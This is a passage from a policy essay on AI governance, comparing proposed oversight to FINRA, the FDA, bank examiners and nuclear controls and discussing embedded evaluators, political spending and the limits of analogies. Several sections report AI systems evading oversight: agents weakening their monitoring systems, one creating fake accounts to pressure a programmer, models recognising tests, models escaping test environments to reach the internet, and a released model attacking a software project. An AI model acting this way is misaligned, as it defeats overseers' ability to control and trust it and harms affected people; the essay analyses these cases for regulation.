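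The GENIUS Act doesn't regulate exchanges. A second bill, the CLARITY Act, would have made them register and keep customers' assets separate. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 it needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate and got 49, with 50 senators against.

WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the main objections to the bill. It would have split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with most going to the CFTC, which critics saw as an attempt to avoid the SEC, the stricter regulator. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in a year, and Democrats thought the bill did too little to stop officials from profiting. They particularly disliked leaving enforcement to the Justice Department, which was led by Trump's former lawyer. Community banks also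 opposed the bill because it would have let cryptocurrency companies pay customers interest on stablecoins without following the rules for banks.

Two House Democrats said on 1 December that they could see a way to pass a new version of the CLARITY Act in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027*. Senator-elect Andy Barr would rather the SEC and CFTC base their own rules on the failed bill, as MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* reports. Four years after FTX's bankruptcy, Congress still hasn't passed a law, beyond the general laws against fraud, to stop an exchange from doing what FTX did.

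### How FINRA supervises brokers

American stockbrokers have long had to keep customers' money separate from their own, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of the checking. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

A US firm that sells shares to the public must join FINRA and pay its fees, and its brokers must pass FINRA's exams. FINRA's examiners inspect the firm's records, and its computers search trading data for signs of manipulation. If a broker steals from a customer, FINRA can fine the broker or ban them from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA itself.

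Firms have some reason to want strict rules for their competitors. If a broker fails and customers' assets are missing, a fund that the whole industry pays for covers up to $500,000 per customer, so honest firms lose money when a dishonest one fails.

The system has also failed badly. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been a senior figure in FINRA's predecessor, and his brokerage was a member. A 2009 review for FINRA's board found that examiners had not followed up on facts that deserved more attention. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite detailed warnings from an outsider, so the case isn't evidence that a purely public regulator would have done better.

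The law also limits what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't make the final decision on whether a company may stay in business.

### Hassabis's proposal for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of the body's funding, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent experts would have a majority.

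The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model, open or closed and from any country, would count as a frontier model if it scored above certain thresholds. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

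Hassabis wants the body to consult the developers about the tests at first. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the plan within a day or so, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that somebody should vet models but had argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of the year, but it still did not exist in early December.

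Hassabis's plan starts with a body like FINRA, but that body would end up closer to the FDA. FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave, and a broker doesn't need its permission for each trade. A body that tests every new frontier model and can keep it off the market would be an approval regulator, and would face all the measurement problems that Carpenter and Ezell described. Testers are much less sure how to recognise a model that is hiding an ability than FINRA's examiners are about how to recognise missing money.

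Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. If six companies shared the costs equally, each would provide about 17 percent of the budget. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, supplied a similar share, 12 to 15 percent, of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, moved to the same regulator in 2007, when banks could still choose between agencies fairly easily. A Senate investigation later criticised the office for deferring to Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office. Industry funding is less dangerous if the law sets the fees and no company can avoid them by switching regulators.

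AI developers also lack the brokers' shared fund. If one company's model caused a disaster, the others might suffer from the public reaction, but they wouldn't have to help pay for the damage, so they have less reason than brokers to make sure their competitors are careful.

Foreign developers might not take part. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the American market. That may be enough for a company that sells to American businesses, but it is little incentive for a developer that gives its model weights away.

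### Would the largest companies capture it?

As with an "FDA for AI", critics fear that the largest companies would use such a body to keep out competitors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this charge about the industry's whole campaign for safety rules. The largest companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees. If Congress made those practices law, these companies would have to change little, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to start from scratch.

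According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, Hassabis avoids the problem by exempting models below the frontier. The exemption protects most start-ups and universities, but a small company loses it once its model is good enough to compete, which is when larger companies would most like to slow it down. Still, the cost of testing probably wouldn't stop such a company. If training the model had cost $500 million and the review cost $10 million, the review would add 2 percent to the training cost.

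A company represented on the board might learn what a competitor was about to release, or press for thresholds that its own model had already passed. Independent members could prevent some of this if competitors' staff had no access to test results.

Capture could also make the tests too easy, because the developers, who have the most expertise, would help to write the first ones and would all benefit from a low standard. Competitors normally risk breaking antitrust law if they agree to sell less. A coordinated slowdown would be easier to defend legally if the government supervised it, which is a good reason not to leave it to the companies.

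### Examiners whom the company can send away

Until such a body exists, the main substitutes are voluntary agreements by the companies. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

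The accord's third layer is an outside evaluator, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most ambitious version so far. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legal advice or certain details of how the models are built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

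METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

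According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners home, and their regulator can order the bank to stop a risky practice. In September, Gyges (2026) had objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic would be able to revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, since some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them.

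The objection about authority is correct, but the one about independence is harder to judge. METR has relied mainly on donations rather than fees from the companies it evaluates, and its October review of Anthropic's risk report was quite critical. Still, friendships can affect which questions people ask, and readers can't see which ones they left out.

OpenAI's version is more limited. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests.

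In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

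Apollo's terms on publication are better. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

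The restrictions on conversations could keep assessors from learning about wrongdoing. Much of the evidence against Bankman-Fried came from colleagues and internal messages, while his auditors had worked from the records FTX gave them. An employee who has noticed something wrong may not want the company to know they are talking to an assessor.

| | Who can publish? | Who can compel the company? |
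|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Their reports are mostly confidential | The government |
| FINRA | FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions | FINRA, subject to review by the SEC |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, after narrow redactions | Nobody |
| Assessors at OpenAI | The assessors, after redactions and possible delays | Nobody |

METR's staff can thus tell the public what they found, which bank examiners usually can't do. Publicity is weaker than a legal order, but it may influence a company that wants customers and investors to consider it careful.

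For now, most compulsion comes from authorities investigating past incidents. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. AI Central reports that the commission planned to demand documents and testimony, including from METR.

Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first state law of its kind. A developer won't be able to cancel the requirement if it dislikes the results, but it could look for a more lenient auditor if the rules let it choose. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other work auditors could do for companies they audit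 and creating a board to inspect auditors. Financial auditors can also rely on detailed standards for what counts as a debt, but no comparable standards exist yet for deciding whether an AI model is under control.

### Political spending

Congress could make any of these arrangements compulsory, and both industries have spent heavily to influence who is elected to it. Fairshake is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers are the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 it spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four percentage points.

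Brown ran again in 2026 and won. Fairshake had committed $30 million against him in September, shortly after the CLARITY Act failed, and cryptocurrency funds spent more than $60 million in total on the race. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* puts the funds' spending in the 2026 campaign as a whole at $170 million.

Brown's loss in 2024 and win in 2026 are weak evidence of what the industry's spending achieved. Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, so Brown might have had the same results without it. The threat of spending may matter more than the advertisements. A legislator who saw the industry spend $40 million in Ohio may avoid the subject of cryptocurrency, and election results would not show this. The industry also kept many allies in the House, where its lobby group Stand With Crypto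 counted 226 supporters and 106 critics among the representatives elected in November.

AI companies and investors copied the method. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate state laws and shares a strategist with Fairshake. Its first public target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

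Unlike the cryptocurrency industry, AI companies are spending on both sides. Public First Action, founded by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic may sincerely want those safeguards, but it would also be among the companies best prepared to meet them. Both AI funds support Republicans as well as Democrats, so the Democratic victory in November wasn't a clear win for either fund.

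The new majority will probably be harder on both industries. MeriTalk reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a long-standing critic of cryptocurrency, is likely to chair the Banking Committee. She called the White House's AI accord "a recipe for disaster".

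## Where the comparisons break down

Marcus compared AI models with drugs, Hassabis compared AI developers with stockbrokers, and Vermeer compared model weights with encryption software. Each comparison leads to a different policy. Philosophers have found ways to tell good comparisons from bad ones, though nobody has produced a complete set of rules.

### How an argument by analogy works

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this example to explain the general form of an argument by analogy. Two things share some known features, and one has a further feature, so the other may have it too.

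Reid's argument is weak because a planet can have moons and a regular day and still be too cold for life. More similarities of this kind wouldn't help. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the shared features and the one we infer.

A better example comes from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. It also resembled morphine chemically. Schaumann guessed that it would relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. The same action on the nervous system could plausibly cause both the curled tails and the pain relief, so the curled tails were a good reason to expect pain relief.

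Hesse's condition may be slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods, which attracted electricity, would also attract lightning. He made this prediction without knowing the cause, but he concluded only, "Let the experiment be made." A comparison that is good enough to justify an experiment may not be good enough to justify a law.

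Encryption is a sound comparison for published model weights. Export controls on encryption software failed largely because it was so easy to copy. Published weights are also easy to copy, so controls on them will probably fail too.

The fact that publishing software flaws has generally helped defenders does not show that publishing research on how to misuse AI will also help them. Matthijs Maas explains why in *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors from the Institute for Law & AI. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because vendors can repair it, but many of the weaknesses that AI could exploit are in society. If a paper shows how to imitate a relative's voice on the phone, vendors can't issue a patch that stops grandparents from being deceived.

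### Choosing the comparison that suits the policy

Maas collected 55 ways of describing AI and the policies they tend to favour. People who call AI a field of science usually want open publication, while people who call it a strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, worry about rival states. Calling it a product suggests that ordinary safety law is enough, but product law doesn't cover dangers that arise during development, such as an unreleased model breaking into another company's computers.

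The choice of comparison can also affect court cases. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures, which makes training look like copying. Others compared the programs to an art inspector who measures every picture but keeps none, which makes training look more like study.

Critics therefore suspect that people start with a policy and then look for a history to support it. Sam Altman has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Vermeer also cites a call for openness published by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and a campaign for a pause in AI research like the one geneticists observed in the 1970s. The same history can support opposite policies. According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a 2024 report to Congress recommended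 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI before China, while others cite nuclear history in support of a treaty.

These motives don't make the comparisons wrong. An inspection agency for AI would work or fail for the same reasons whether or not Altman's company benefited from it. A better check is to ask people to accept the inconvenient parts of their own comparison. In 1946, for example, Congress gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, so anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI should explain why the government shouldn't also own the resulting models.

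The choice of words may also matter less than critics fear. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" group was keener on law enforcement and the "virus" group on measures resembling public health, but most people in both groups preferred law enforcement.

A bad comparison does more damage once it becomes part of a legal definition. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas recommends asking which features a comparison hides and which other comparisons would fit the same facts.

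### Matching the method to the technology

Vermeer's study for RAND compares four older technologies on traits that affect how governments can control them, and tries not to favour any one technology. "Dual use" here means having both civilian and military uses.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (1970s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
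| Dual use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive or difficult to develop? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that officials can control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each kind of AI can be matched to the column it most resembles. If the risks are small, Vermeer recommends treating the AI like the early internet, with the government paying for some research and leaving the standards to engineers. Dangerous AI that needs scarce hardware belongs closer to the nuclear column. But international controls also require countries to agree that the danger is real, and Vermeer doubts that vague or speculative risks will persuade them.

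Matching a particular model to a column in Vermeer's table is more useful than asking what "AI" in general resembles, but a model can change columns. It fits the nuclear column while its developer is training it on scarce chips, then moves towards the encryption column as soon as the developer publishes the weights. A government using the table would have to decide in advance how to respond to that change.

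Malcolm Murray, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on risk management, instead picks a different field for each of four traits of AI risk:

- **Fast change.** Banks make one person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly to discuss new threats. AI companies could do the same for risks such as malware or discrimination.
- **Adversaries.** A method from cybersecurity, called FAIR, assesses the attacker and the defences separately. For AI, this would mean examining a model's likely misusers and its tools as well as the model itself.
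- **Breadth.** Large companies face everything from lawsuits to broken supply chains, so they use both internal and external auditors, who may notice different problems.
- **Harm to society.** Environmental assessors combine several kinds of harm, such as damage to health and to wildlife, and give different weights to different kinds of evidence.

Murray thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI because nuclear technology changes slowly, but Vermeer finds nuclear controls useful because officials can track uranium. Murray is asking how companies can manage risk better internally, while Vermeer is asking what governments can control.

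Murray's suggestions also need less evidence because they do little harm if the comparison turns out to be poor. An unnecessary committee wastes a little of its members' time, while an unsuitable licensing system could keep useful models from millions of people or lead them to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

### Rules that came after disasters

Congress strengthened drug law after the elixir and thalidomide, and the Pentagon paid for an emergency team after the Morris worm. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States had no safety guidelines for federally owned dams until 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Critics of historical comparisons reply that waiting for a disaster before acting won't work if nobody could recover from it.

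The strength of this objection depends partly on whether smaller disasters come first. Suppose AI disasters happen at random, and survivable ones are 19 times as common as unsurvivable ones. The first disaster then has a 95 percent chance of being survivable. But if governments respond to only one survivable disaster in ten, the chance that an unsurvivable one happens before they act rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

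In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to a *Foreign Affairs* analysis reported in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. The analysis argues that these incidents are unlikely to create lasting political pressure, because they did no large-scale damage and are remote from most people's lives. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could also go unreported unless officials interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

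Safety rules don't always follow a disaster. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered microbe could cause cancer. Researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research with restrictions, which American guidelines soon reflected.

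Vermeer thinks Asilomar worked because a fairly small group of researchers agreed about a narrow, technical risk. AI developers have much more money at stake and disagree about the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause on powerful AI systems, but even many of its signatories ignored it. Asilomar shows that people can act before a disaster, but it offers little help with persuading competitors to do so.

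Behrens and Özcan suggest borrowing the rules that other industries adopted after accidents. In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within the limit. For example, an American nuclear operator must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year.

An AI regulator could copy this division of responsibility without waiting for an accident, but the number is harder to copy. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has similar data on how an AI model might cause a catastrophe, so any figure a regulator demanded now would probably be a guess.

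### Drugs and ledgers don't pursue goals

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI policies fail when they treat AI systems only as tools. The systems also act, and their effects are not fully predictable or fully caused by any one person.

Unlike medicines, AI agents can act to get around the controls placed on them. Some have weakened the systems that monitor them, and one created fake accounts to pressure a programmer. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to rely on approval before release, the main part of drug regulation that people want to apply to AI.

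The objection is weaker against the comparison with finance, because legislators wrote many financial rules expecting that some people would cheat. Banks require a second person to approve large payments, and examiners check the records themselves instead of relying on what employees tell them. Similarly, a developer can let an agent propose changes to how it is monitored but require someone else to approve them.

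Even these rules may work less well for AI. Fear of prison helps keep bankers honest, but no court can imprison a model. A second approval is also worth less if it comes from a copy of the same model. Suppose a checker misses 10 percent of harmful actions. Two such checkers with independent errors would both miss only 1 percent, but two copies of the same model could both miss the same 10 percent.

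*The Digital Gorilla* is right that tools are an incomplete model for AI, but some policies based on that model are worth keeping. A company still chooses which computers its AI agent can reach, and a court can hold the company responsible for that choice.

### The case for treating AI as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend applying the lessons of past technologies to AI. They assume that AI is similar enough for established patterns to hold unless there is specific evidence that they don't. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, because everyone would then depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same flaws.

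Their best example is a fraudulent email. A criminal can ask a model for a persuasive message without revealing its purpose, so the request looks the same as one for marketing. Training the model to refuse such requests would also block honest users. Email filters and secure browsers work better, and they also protect against fraudulent messages that people write themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about AI that acts against its makers' intentions. They call the risk of catastrophe from such AI "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owners, they argue, would notice and shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

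Organisations can reasonably expect to catch a clumsy robot's misbehaviour early, but Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project in the UK exercise. A system can evidently pass earlier checks and still misbehave in a new situation. The incident weakens the argument that organisations will catch such behaviour early, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

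*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They explain that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but not their view of misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. For misuse, they ask whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

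Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made good use of them. They admit that earlier changes were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down major shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI.

Project Glasswing gives some reason to doubt that defenders will keep their advantage. AI has found flaws much faster than maintainers have repaired them, and attackers can exploit a flaw before it is repaired.

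Many of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, would help even if their view of AI is wrong. The disagreement is about measures such as encouraging open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede would help with ordinary AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Resilience also depends on society still being able to recover, so it can't fully address the fear of a disaster that nobody survives.

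### What a partial comparison can still offer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In response to the objection that a bomb and a general-purpose program have little in common, Hatz argues that researchers often learn from the differences. For example, some researchers proposed monitoring chips after noticing that inspectors can't count copies of a model as they count uranium.

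One of the studies also draws a lesson from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study concludes that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. This warning is plausible, but the negotiations happened only once, so nobody can know whether fairer terms would have succeeded.

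Without comparisons, policymakers would have to rely on theory and AI's short history. A partial comparison is better than that if people look for how the two cases differ. Researchers can spend months looking for these differences, but politicians who announce a new Manhattan Project for AI usually don't look for them.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more suspicious of such comparisons in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He notes that a "computer" was originally a person who did calculations for a living. The machines eventually replaced those people, but anyone who judged the machines by their name would have missed almost everything else they went on to do.

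Barak has similar doubts about the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which stitch together words from their training data without understanding them. The description is partly accurate, because developers train the models to predict text. But someone who relied on it would have expected only a slight improvement when OpenAI enlarged GPT-3 from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion. The model's chance of guessing the next piece of text did rise only from about 14 to 18 percent, but its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers rose from 9 to 94 percent.

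Barak often uses metaphors in teaching and doesn't want to abolish them. He suggests narrowing "AI is like X" to a claim about one aspect of AI, or one type of system used in a particular way. Someone could still say that published weights are like encryption software because anyone can copy them. But someone who says that AI needs an FDA would have to name the kind of model, its use and the harm that a trial could measure.
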